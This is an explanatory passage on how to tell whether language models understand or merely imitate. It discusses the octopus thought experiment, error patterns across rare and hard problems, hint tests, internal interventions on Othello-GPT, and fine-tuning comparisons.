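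In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a different objection, arguing that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning because text doesn't contain the things that words refer to. They imagined an octopus that learns to imitate two people's messages by listening to an undersea cable. Its imitation fails when one of them is facing a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks. Language models now answer questions like that sensibly. Bender and Koller could reply that the web describes so many emergencies that the question is no longer unfamiliar, but that reply would make their claim harder to test.

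### Which evidence separates the explanations?

A failure rate alone is weak evidence of imitation without understanding, because a system with partial understanding would also fail on some unfamiliar cases. Tests that show what the failures have in common are more informative.

If a system makes more errors as problems get rarer, that suggests it relies on familiar examples. Errors that increase with difficulty instead suggest a general method with limited capacity. Suppose two systems each get 20% of the answers wrong on a test with equal numbers of four kinds of problem.

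| Kind of problem | Errors, system A | Errors, system B |
|---|---|---|
| Common and easy | 2% | 2% |
| Rare and easy | 34% | 6% |
| Common and hard | 6% | 34% |
| Rare and hard | 38% | 38% |

A system looks more like an imitator if it fails on unfamiliar cases that are no harder than familiar ones. Difficulty has to be measured independently, for example by the number of steps a problem requires or by how well people do on it. GPT-4's trouble with ciphers in 2023 was good evidence of imitation because it did worse on improbable messages, which took no more steps to decode. KataGo similarly misjudged Go positions with a ring-shaped group of stones, which amateurs find easy. But people also do worse on rare cases, so how much worse a system does matters more than whether it does worse at all.

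A hint can show that a system has knowledge it isn't using. If a model fails a sum in base 9 but succeeds after a reminder to carry at nine, it probably had the method already. Researchers should also give the hint to a system known to lack the method, to check that the hint doesn't supply it. When a hint fails, as in the Tower of Hanoi tests, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have understood the method but made a mistake applying it.

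Evidence from inside a network is strongest when researchers change the internal activity and correctly predict the effect on behaviour, as they did with Othello-GPT. Even then, the evidence applies only to the behaviour they tested. Othello-GPT used its record of the board to choose moves, but this doesn't show whether a model would use such a record for a different task.

How quickly a network learns a new task can help answer that question, if the comparison is fair. Quick learning might only mean that the task is easy, so researchers should also train a copy of the network that had no earlier training on the same few examples. Vafa and colleagues did this with small tasks whose answers depended only on the true state of the game. They scored how often a network gave the same answer for identical states and different answers for different states. In a simple world of five positions along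 a line, earlier training raised the scores of an LSTM, an older type of network, from 0.46 to 0.78 for identical states and from 0.72 to 0.92 for different ones. In Othello, earlier training didn't help the transformer, which scored 0.70 for identical boards and 0.62 for different boards, while the copy without it scored 0.71 and 0.84.
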